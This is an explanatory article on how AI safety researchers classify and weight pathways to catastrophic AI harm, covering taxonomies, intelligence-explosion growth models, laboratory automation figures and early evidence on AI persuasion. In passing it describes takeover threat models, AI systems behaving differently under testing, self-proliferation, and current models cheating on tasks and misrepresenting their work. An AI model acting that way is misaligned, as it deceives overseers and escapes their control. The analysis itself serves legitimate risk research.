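# How plausible are the main pathways to dangerous AI capabilities, and how are they weighted?

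## What is a pathway to dangerous AI capabilities, and what does it mean to weight one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Most of what they can do is useful, but some of the same abilities could help cause mass harm. A system that finds security flaws for a company's engineers can also find them for criminals. Researchers often describe these risks as pathways, meaning causal routes by which an AI system gains a dangerous capability that then leads to mass harm. The main candidates are AI speeding up AI research, AI manipulating people, people using AI to seize or keep political power, AI helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, and AI escaping human control.

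Governments, companies and funders cannot give every pathway the same attention, so analysts try to weight them. A weight is usually either a pathway's likelihood or the share of total risk an analyst assigns to it. Writers use "pathway" and "weight" loosely, so two people can appear to disagree about a risk when they have measured different things.

### Dangerous capabilities

A common reference point for definitions is the AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups. One group is AI systems with dangerous capabilities, meaning those that raise a system's potential to cause mass harm. The definition lists eight: deception, weapons development and acquisition, persuasion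 and manipulation, political strategy, cyber-offence, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. According to Slattery and colleagues, the harm may come from malicious people, a failure in the system, or misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend.

The list goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which discusses how developers should test models for the most serious dangers. Its table has nine entries, one more than the list. The extra entry is long-horizon planning, the ability to make plans with many dependent steps and adapt them when something goes wrong. Slattery and colleagues leave it out of their short definition but discuss it in their longer description. A later web page for general readers, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*,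 also omits political strategy and AI development, the two capabilities most relevant to political takeover and self-improvement.

Political strategy is the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use influence. AI development covers both building new AI systems and making the people who build them much more productive. A system has situational awareness if it can distinguish between training, testing and real use, which would let it behave differently in each. Self-proliferation means that a system breaks out of the environment where it runs, earns money, buys computing power and uses it to run more AI systems.

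Shevlane and colleagues did not claim the list was complete. They left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, even though an attacker or a misaligned system would need them. They also expected the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, and pointed out that a user, hired workers or another AI system can supply a missing one. A system can therefore be dangerous without having every skill on the list, and a single skill may be fairly harmless alone.

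A capability also has to be used before it harms anyone. Shevlane and colleagues therefore separate what a model can do from its propensity to do harm, and want developers to test both. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is misaligned. This is a sensible rule for a safety test, where a false alarm does less harm than a miss. It is less helpful for weighting pathways, because it assumes the misuse or misalignment whose probability the analyst is trying to estimate.

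Testing a model is also of limited use for assessing structural risks, which Shevlane and colleagues exclude. These risks depend heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. A test can show that a model is good at political strategy, but it reveals little about whether a country's courts and army would resist a leader who used the model.

### The parts of a pathway

A full description of a pathway explains how the capability arises, who or what directs it, and how its use causes harm. Writers often fail to distinguish these three parts.

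Slattery and colleagues name four possible origins of a capability. Developers may design it into the system, it may emerge unpredictably during training, the system may acquire it through tools, or a user may provide it. Whatever its origin, intelligence agencies, armies, criminals or terrorists may direct the capability, or a misaligned system may use it for its own ends. The harm may come through an epidemic, a collapsed power grid, or a regime that nobody can remove.

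In a hypothetical case, a company lets its AI systems do most of its research, and each generation helps build a better one. This feedback loop, in which more capable AI improves AI faster, is called recursive self-improvement. One generation turns out to be exceptionally good at political strategy, which nobody at the company planned. A president obtains the system and uses it to work out which judges and officers will give way under pressure, and after two years no opposition party can contest an election. In this case, "self-improvement" describes how the capability arose, and "political use" describes who directed it. The harm came through the capture of courts and elections.

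Any of these parts could change while the others stay the same. The company might have trained the system for political work directly, without self-improvement, and the president would have used it in the same way. Or the self-improved system might have gone to a terrorist group or escaped human control. "Self-improvement" and "political takeover" therefore overlap, and an analyst who adds their probabilities counts the president's scenario twice.

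The same difficulty arises in surveys. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the repository's risks, including "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks". They explain that the weapons category requires a person who deliberately uses AI, while harm from dangerous capabilities could also result from misalignment or accident. They concede that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

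### Earlier classifications

Attempts to map the pathways are older than the current generation of AI. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts them into eight categories by the cause of the danger and by whether the system became dangerous before or after its release. Its examples range from the ordinary to the very unlikely.

| Timing | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
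|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An army builds a killer robot, or an insider sabotages the software | Designers give the system goals that do not match human values | People obtain a complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A "seed" AI improves itself and stops following its built-in rules |
| After deployment | Hackers reverse the goal of a system that was meant to cure cancer | The system misreads a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit that keeps the system friendly | A superhuman system passes every test for years, then takes over |

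Yampolskiy noted that the line between "before" and "after" blurs for a system that keeps changing itself. Slattery and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary AI development, where companies release, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles. Slattery and colleagues adapted Yampolskiy's grid to record who or what causes a risk, whether the outcome was intended, and when it occurs. They classified 42% of the risks in their database as caused by AI systems and 38% as caused by people.

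Those percentages describe what earlier authors chose to write about. Weapons and cyberattacks appear in 60% of the documents and dangerous capabilities in 26%, but this does not mean the first is more than twice as likely. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture likelihood or severity. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) likewise describes the original grid as an attempt to cover every path to a dangerous system, regardless of likelihood or severity.

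Yampolskiy did, however, consider deliberately malicious AI the most dangerous type, because a designer who wants to do harm can include any of the other faults on purpose. This is a reasonable argument about how bad such a system could be and how hard it would be to stop, but it does not establish how many people would try to build one or how many would succeed.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* uses different dimensions, namely how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the catastrophe. Power runs from narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, through "young" AI slightly above human level, to "mature" AI that has taken over the world. Agency may lie with people who make errors, intend mass murder, or accept a small chance of disaster for private gain. It may also lie with the AI, with the relation between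 the AI and its makers, with many actors caught in something like an arms race, or with nobody. For example, a mistaken command to a robot army is human error at the narrow stage, while a mature system that sacrifices everything to a trivial goal, known as a "paperclip maximizer", is a problem of misaligned AI.

Because power tends to grow over time, the level of power gives a rough idea of how long society has to prepare, and the location of agency shows where to aim prevention. Turchin and Denkenberger found several dozen distinct scenarios and concluded that no single solution would cover them all. They guessed that the danger peaks between the first self-improving AI and the moment when AI holds global power, but left the relative probability of each risk to future work.

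In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kaj Sotala draws a more general conclusion from this variety. He argues that the risk is disjunctive, meaning that any one of several scenarios could lead to disaster. He was responding to a common criticism of the standard story, in which a laboratory builds a superintelligent machine that escapes and conquers the world. Critics object that this story needs many specific things to go wrong in sequence, and they are right that each added detail makes it less likely. But other scenarios could still lead to disaster even if this one is unlikely. For example, if engineers learned to confine an AI system perfectly, its owners might still release it for profit or out of misplaced confidence. They might also keep it confined and follow all of its advice, because the advice had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk a job by ignoring it.

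The routes can also overlap. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) described four ways for AI to gain an overwhelming advantage. Sotala stressed that they are not mutually exclusive, since an AI that had gained power gradually could later find a way to become far more capable.

Sotala's argument shows that blocking one route is not enough. It does not show that the total risk is high, because each route could be extremely improbable. The routes are also not always independent, since some share a step, and blocking that step can reduce the risk from all of them. Saeri and colleagues observe that one model can assist with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so a safeguard on the model could in principle reduce several risks at once.

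### Decisive and major strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for an AI system to achieve complete world domination. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala adds the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and cause ten million or more deaths.

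The difference matters because a system can do catastrophic damage without being able to take control. An AI that killed hundreds of millions of people in an attack that also destroyed it would not have had a decisive advantage. A major advantage also wouldn't require superhuman ability in every field. Sotala points to "crucial capabilities", such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, any of which might be sufficient at a high enough level. That level depends on the defences of the time.

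The distinction also affects when an AI system might turn against people. A single system with no rivals would have reason to wait until success was nearly certain. If several systems exist, each risks another moving first, and Sotala argues that one might therefore act early, even with a slim chance of success. A failed takeover could still be a catastrophe, so an estimate of the probability of AI takeover will leave out disasters that an estimate for AI catastrophe includes.

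Thresholds of harm vary just as widely. Shevlane and colleagues call a risk extreme if it could kill tens of thousands of people, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or seriously disrupt the political order. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at about one million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction or the end of civilisation. A cyberattack that killed 50,000 people and cost 20 billion dollars would meet only the first of these thresholds.

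### Four meanings of weight

Even when analysts agree on the pathway, the threshold and the period, "weight" can still mean any of four quantities. The simplest is absolute probability, the chance *p* that this pathway causes a catastrophe within the period. The share of risk is the probability that this pathway was responsible, given that some AI catastrophe has happened. It equals *p*/*P*, where *P* is the chance of any AI catastrophe. Expected harm is *p* multiplied by the average size of the harm. Priority is how much expected harm the next unit of money or work would remove.

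An example with an invented pathway and made-up figures shows how these can differ. A criminal group uses AI to write malware that shuts down power grids in several countries for weeks, killing two million people. The only other pathway is an AI takeover that kills one billion, and the two never occur together. If utilities spent 100 million dollars on spare transformers and manual controls, the probability of the grid attack would fall by a quarter. The same sum spent on preventing a takeover would cut its probability by one part in a thousand.

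| Measure | Grid attack | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Probability within ten years | 2% | 0.5% |
| Share of total risk | 80% | 20% |
| Expected deaths | 40,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Expected deaths averted by the next $100 million | 10,000 | 5,000 |

The grid attack comes first on probability and share, a distant second on expected harm, and first again on priority.

Within one analyst's estimates, probability and share always rank the pathways in the same order, because every share has the same denominator. But a pathway can have a higher probability and a smaller share in another analyst's estimates. Suppose a colleague puts the grid attack at 3% and takeover at 9%. She thinks the grid attack is more likely than the first analyst does, but its share of the risk is 25% instead of 80%. So someone can say that cyberattacks make up most of AI risk and still think they are very unlikely. Shares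 also need a rule for mixed cases, such as the president with the self-improved system, or they will add up to more than 100%.

Risk managers usually set priorities by expected harm. Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000, which they say advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. Under that rule, more than 99% of the budget in the invented case would go to takeover, even though spending the next $100 million on the grids would avert twice as many expected deaths as spending it on takeover. People asked for their own priorities may also depart from expected harm for other reasons. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth by severity.

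Priority is the measure closest to a decision, but also the most fragile, because it depends on an estimate of how well a countermeasure would work. If the same 100 million dollars cut the probability of takeover by 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, it would avert 50,000 expected deaths and takeover would rank first.

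## How plausible is it that AI systems rapidly improve themselves?

The idea that machines could improve themselves is about sixty years old. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" and that machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

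Good's argument does not establish how much better each machine would be, or how long it would take to build. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than its predecessor, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on. Every machine improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first machine's predecessor. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink like this, or that arrive faster and faster.

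Economists and AI researchers are now trying to work out whether that would happen. One of the broadest attempts is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research and development (R&D) almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

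### What counts as recursive self-improvement

In a research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two economists surveyed how writers use the term "recursive self-improvement." Some apply it whenever AI helps to improve AI, even as a programmer's assistant. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that builds its successors without people. Recursive self-improvement is already happening by the loosest definition, but nobody has shown the strictest kind.

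The loosest definition, from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how observers disagree about the same AI-assisted research. Some see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see a useful tool, comparable to a spreadsheet replacing paper.

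In October 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would be acceptable. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reports that the suggestions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members had different outcomes in mind. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI that stays mostly in the digital world, others AI that runs factories and robots, and others AI whose reasoning people could no longer follow.

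The narrower term "self-sustaining acceleration" avoids some of this confusion. It means that AI progress keeps speeding up because of its own feedback, without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Chan and colleagues consider it necessary for a software-driven explosion, and researchers can test for it using a model.

### The growth model

Most current models start from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

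d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, and the left-hand side is the speed at which it rises. *E* is research effort, which you can think of as the number of effective researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same absolute amount to *A* every month, so the percentage growth rate of *A* falls over time.

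As long as people do the research, *E* grows only when companies hire. Full automation changes this, because a more efficient AI system lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If software quality doubles, so does the workforce, and *E* equals *A* multiplied by some constant *k*. Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

where *c* is another constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *c* × *A*^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the rate falls. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if *r* is exactly 1, and fades if *r* is below 1.

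Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same values and starts from a growth rate that, if constant, would double software quality every 4.5 months. Because growth speeds up, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months, and each later doubling takes about 24% less time than the one before. Even infinitely many doublings would therefore take only about 17 months in total. At that point the formula gives infinite software quality, and the model has broken down.

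With λ at 0.90 and everything else unchanged, *r* is about 0.89 and each doubling takes about 8% longer than the last.

| Doubling | Months taken, λ = 1.40 | Months taken, λ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 2nd | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 3rd | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 5th | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 10th | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| All ten together | 15.5 | 67 |

In the second case, software still becomes about a thousand times better, but this takes more than five years instead of 16 months, and progress keeps slowing.

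Chan and colleagues also report a figure of about 17 months, but this one is the time until progress would be ten times as fast as today, so that a year's worth takes about five weeks. The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. On that assumption, the model breaks down after 19 months.

These numbers are all illustrations, not forecasts, as Li and colleagues stress about their own. Time is counted only from the point when AI does all of the research, and the calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. It also assumes smooth progress. When Li and colleagues instead simulated improvements arriving at random, they found that the breakdown date depends heavily on the size of each improvement. If each improvement makes the software 1% better, 90% of the simulated dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each one doubles the software's quality, the range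 is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

### How well anyone knows *r*

The result depends on whether *r* is above 1, and the evidence for that is thin. The values in the example are averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. But according to Chan and colleagues, the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which growth would fade.

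The average for λ, 1.40, is also odd. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, but Ord and other modellers assume that λ cannot exceed 1, because researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. The estimate may be this high because some gains attributed to researchers came from computing power. Chan and colleagues point out that the two grew together during this period, and that some software advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when a company has a great deal of computing power. If computing power stopped growing, *r* would be lower than the historical record suggests.

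Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, and they assume that an AI researcher's value rises only in proportion to its ability. If one outstanding researcher can do work that no number of mediocre ones could, gains in ability would add more to research effort than the estimates assume. Ho and Whitfill had to measure effort by counting how many people had published papers, which could bias the result either way.

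Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued earlier that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Later estimates favour that conclusion only weakly, and they extrapolate far beyond the data, because economists have tested equations like this one against growth of a few per cent a year.

### Experiments need computing power

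The most serious objection to the model is that research requires chips as well as researchers, because an idea for training a better system usually has to be tested. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for 100 large experiments a month, and then gains a million AI researchers but no additional chips. If progress depends on the number of large experiments, most of the new researchers will have to wait to test their ideas.

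The number of AI systems doing research could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. AI systems produce roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a wide error by giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

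The outcome depends on how far these extra minds could make up for the missing chips. They could choose experiments more carefully, design them better, or learn more from small trials. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A high σ means labour can easily replace computing power, while at σ = 0 extra labour adds nothing without extra computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the conditions for an explosion in each case. In the symbols used above, these are as follows.

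| Can labour replace computing power? | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easily (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | λ multiplied by labour's weight in research is greater than β |
| Poorly (σ below 1) | β is below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

The top row is the familiar condition that *r* exceeds 1. In the middle row, the values from the worked example produce an explosion only if labour's weight is above 72%. The bottom row nearly rules out an explosion, because one would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

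Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Using raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour and computing power replace each other easily. But experiments also grew as the models did. When they instead counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

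The data cannot settle which estimate is right. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

More efficient software may not remove the obstacle, since it reduces the compute each experiment needs but also increases the effective size of the next large model. Learning more from small experiments might remove it. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve those methods. If AI systems kept getting better at such extrapolation, large experiments would become less necessary. If they only matched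 human researchers, the second estimate would be a strong reason to expect an acceleration to stall.

### When people still do part of the work

Companies are likely to automate research one task at a time, though full automation is a convenient assumption. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps others and higher output pays for more research. Both effects add to the feedback. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, in the purely mathematical sense that the model's output becomes infinite.

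The six-year figure depends on the generous assumption that tasks only people can do create no bottlenecks. The economists make this assumption in their main equations, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary of the research in World Commerce Review. They consider such bottlenecks important in reality, but argue that automating new tasks fast enough can outweigh these bottlenecks. They also note that an economy just past the threshold for explosive growth might take many decades to show it, so crossing the threshold need not mean a sudden change.

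*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes this bottleneck in its model. The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets more AI labor for some tasks but must wait for people to finish the rest. Improving only capability spreads a fixed stock of chips over more tasks, so a laboratory whose chips can do the work of 5,000 researchers gains the equivalent of at most 5,000 researchers, even if its AI can do everything.

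The capability condition is the easier one to meet. Given Tadepalli's figure for how readily one research task can substitute for another, research output could rise to as much as about 370 times its original level if people kept only a tenth of the tasks and there were enough AI workers to do the rest. Each condition has its own version of *r*, which must again exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

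Tadepalli then drew values at random from these ranges, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Of the variation in outcomes that can be attributed to individual inputs, most comes from uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of draws in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this speed differ by a factor of ten.

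The 49% is best read as reflecting how little is known about one growth rate. It also leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments, so an estimate that accounted for both obstacles would be lower.

### How long each round takes

The standard equation also assumes, unrealistically, that an improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. Real companies first have to train, test and deploy the new system. Ord calls the length of one improvement cycle the generation time, and shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' model with a fixed delay between making progress and using it, growth stays finite at any given time, however short the delay.

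This matters less for the danger than it might seem. Suppose each generation of software takes three months, and the first is twice as good as the software before it, the second four times as good as the first, the third eight times as good as the second, and the fourth sixteen times as good as the third. After a year, the software is 1,024 times as good as at the start. Ord has a separate category for this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time.

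It is unclear how short the generations could become. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding faster training methods. Nobody has direct evidence of how much time either would save.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. It also reported that AI completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% early that year. At OpenAI, AI agents ran for 3.1 working days for every human working day by mid-August.

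These are large changes, but none of them measures how much faster AI is improving. A company can produce five times as much code and still wait just as long for a training run to finish. Li and colleagues point out that the OpenAI figure is not an estimate of research effort or of *r*. They add that OpenAI itself mentions two complications: the company had more computing power over the same period, and people still had to steer the work. Each company also chooses which statistics to report, and Tadepalli observes that it is unclear whether these are the ones that matter.

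Evidence about what AI systems can do is mixed. They have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research, and an automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Conitzer used an ordinary account to ask an AI system to train a language model from scratch. It completed every step without further help and tried improvements when he asked, but the resulting model was poor. This shows that AI can carry out much of the routine work of building AI, but not that it can find the ideas that make the next system better than itself.

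Chan and colleagues also list failures. Current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from the company's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Such failures matter more in a feedback loop than in ordinary office work, because a hidden mistake in one system can affect the systems it helps build.

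*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the feedback loop. It breaks the loop into links and multiplies their strengths together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5%, and that each 1% of extra output improves AI by 0.8%. One trip around the loop then turns a 1% gain into a further 0.4% gain, and the effect dies away. For the loop to sustain itself, each gain would have to produce a further gain at least as large.

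Their rough calculation suggests that feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger. For the present, this is better evidence than the companies' automation figures, because it estimates how automation affects the speed of progress. But two of the economists say in their METR note that the calibration is "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several things that could stop an acceleration early, including shortages of data and computing power, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, citing the same research, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

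### Dates and probabilities

Most published forecasts concern the automation of AI research, which is easier to define than an intelligence explosion. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% probability that AI R&D would be possible with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has predicted a fully automated research system made up of many agents by 2028. Both men know more than outsiders about their companies' systems, but their companies also benefit if people believe automated research is close. The scenario *AI 2027* went further and described superintelligence arriving through self-improvement in 2027.

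Chan and colleagues give no probability, but they expect much more automation over the next few years and want readers to take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They also mention tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations use METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts.

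The date depends heavily on how quickly the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of three months takes about six doublings. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of about three months, the pace since 2024, so this would take 18 months. At the earlier pace of seven months per doubling, it would take three and a half years. Even then, a system that succeeds at long projects half the time would still need someone to identify its failures.

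Clark's 60% and Tadepalli's 49% cannot be multiplied to give a 29% chance of an intelligence explosion, because they describe different scenarios. Clark's figure is for AI research without people by a certain date. Tadepalli's comes from a model of whether growth would keep accelerating if recent trends continued, and that model has no deadline and never reaches full automation. Heavy automation of AI research within a few years currently has much better support than an explosion that might follow it, and no published estimate combines the two into a reliable probability.

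### How faster research could lead to harm

Faster AI progress would kill people only if someone used the resulting systems to attack people or take power, or if the systems themselves acted against people. The self-improvement pathway therefore mainly explains how dangerous capabilities might arise and how little time there might be to prepare for them.

Part of the danger is that defences may not speed up as much as threats. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Defences against cyberattacks might keep pace, since attackers and defenders both work mostly in software.

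Acceleration could also weaken human control. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system that helped to build its successors could pass its aims on to them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. AI would also help research on oversight, but Li and colleagues show that this might not be enough. In their simplified model of a race between capability and oversight, the outcome usually depends on how fast each field responds to extra effort. Giving oversight a larger fixed share of the effort changes the timing, which could be useful, but usually does not change which field leads in the long run.

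Rapid self-improvement could shift political and military power by widening the leader's advantage over its rivals. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 2.5 times better than that of a rival six months behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the same six-month lag makes it about 10,000 times better. A government or company with such a lead might no longer have to fear the competitors, courts or officials who would normally restrain it. The rival could narrow the gap by copying or stealing the leader's software.

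Some dangerous abilities might also improve more slowly than others during rapid progress. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish systems that become better specifically at AI research from systems that become better at a broad range of work. AI research allows fast feedback because an AI agent can change code, run it and measure the result, whereas biology often requires slow and expensive physical experiments. If AI systems rapidly became better at improving AI software, they could therefore become formidable hackers well before they could help much with biological weapons.

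Acceleration is best treated as changing the probability and timing of the other pathways, not as a separate share of the total risk.

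## How plausible is it that AI gains dangerous influence by manipulating people?

Chatbots already change people's opinions in ordinary text conversations, and researchers have measured by how much. Manipulation therefore doesn't depend on a breakthrough in AI research, but it is much less clear how these changes in opinion could add up to mass harm.

Persuasion becomes manipulation when it relies on deception or on influence that people can't detect. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI, describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. Most experiments measure persuasion more broadly, so they also count people who weren't manipulated, such as someone who changes their mind about housing policy after learning accurate facts.

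An AI system, or the people who control it, could gain dangerous influence in three ways, each requiring several steps: persuading many people a little, manipulating a few people with access or authority, or making people dependent on the AI through long personal contact.

| Step | Many people | A few people | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Millions of people agree to talk to a campaign's chatbot | The system reaches a particular official, engineer or officer | People consult the same system every day |
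| Influence | Their opinions move slightly in one direction | The target believes a false story or a one-sided case | They trust its advice and stop checking it elsewhere |
| Action | Enough of them vote or protest differently | The target shares a password, signs an order or approves a release | They follow its advice on votes, money or work |
| Large-scale effect | The change is bigger than the winning margin, and rivals don't cancel it | No second person or safeguard blocks the action | The system steers many users, or one powerful user, in the same direction |

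Even then, a catastrophe requires someone to use the stolen access or the election victory to cause mass harm.

### How persuasive AI is in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, their agreement averaged 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

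Conversation itself made a difference. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than when participants simply read a 200-word message it had written.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal data to tailor arguments to each person, a common fear about AI, made models only slightly more persuasive. Giving the models information about participants, such as their age, politics and reasons for their views, increased the effect by about 0.4 points. Telling models to provide facts and evidence helped more, making them 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

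Training also mattered more than size. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, and used it to pick each chatbot reply from at least 12 options. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the safeguards of a large AI company.

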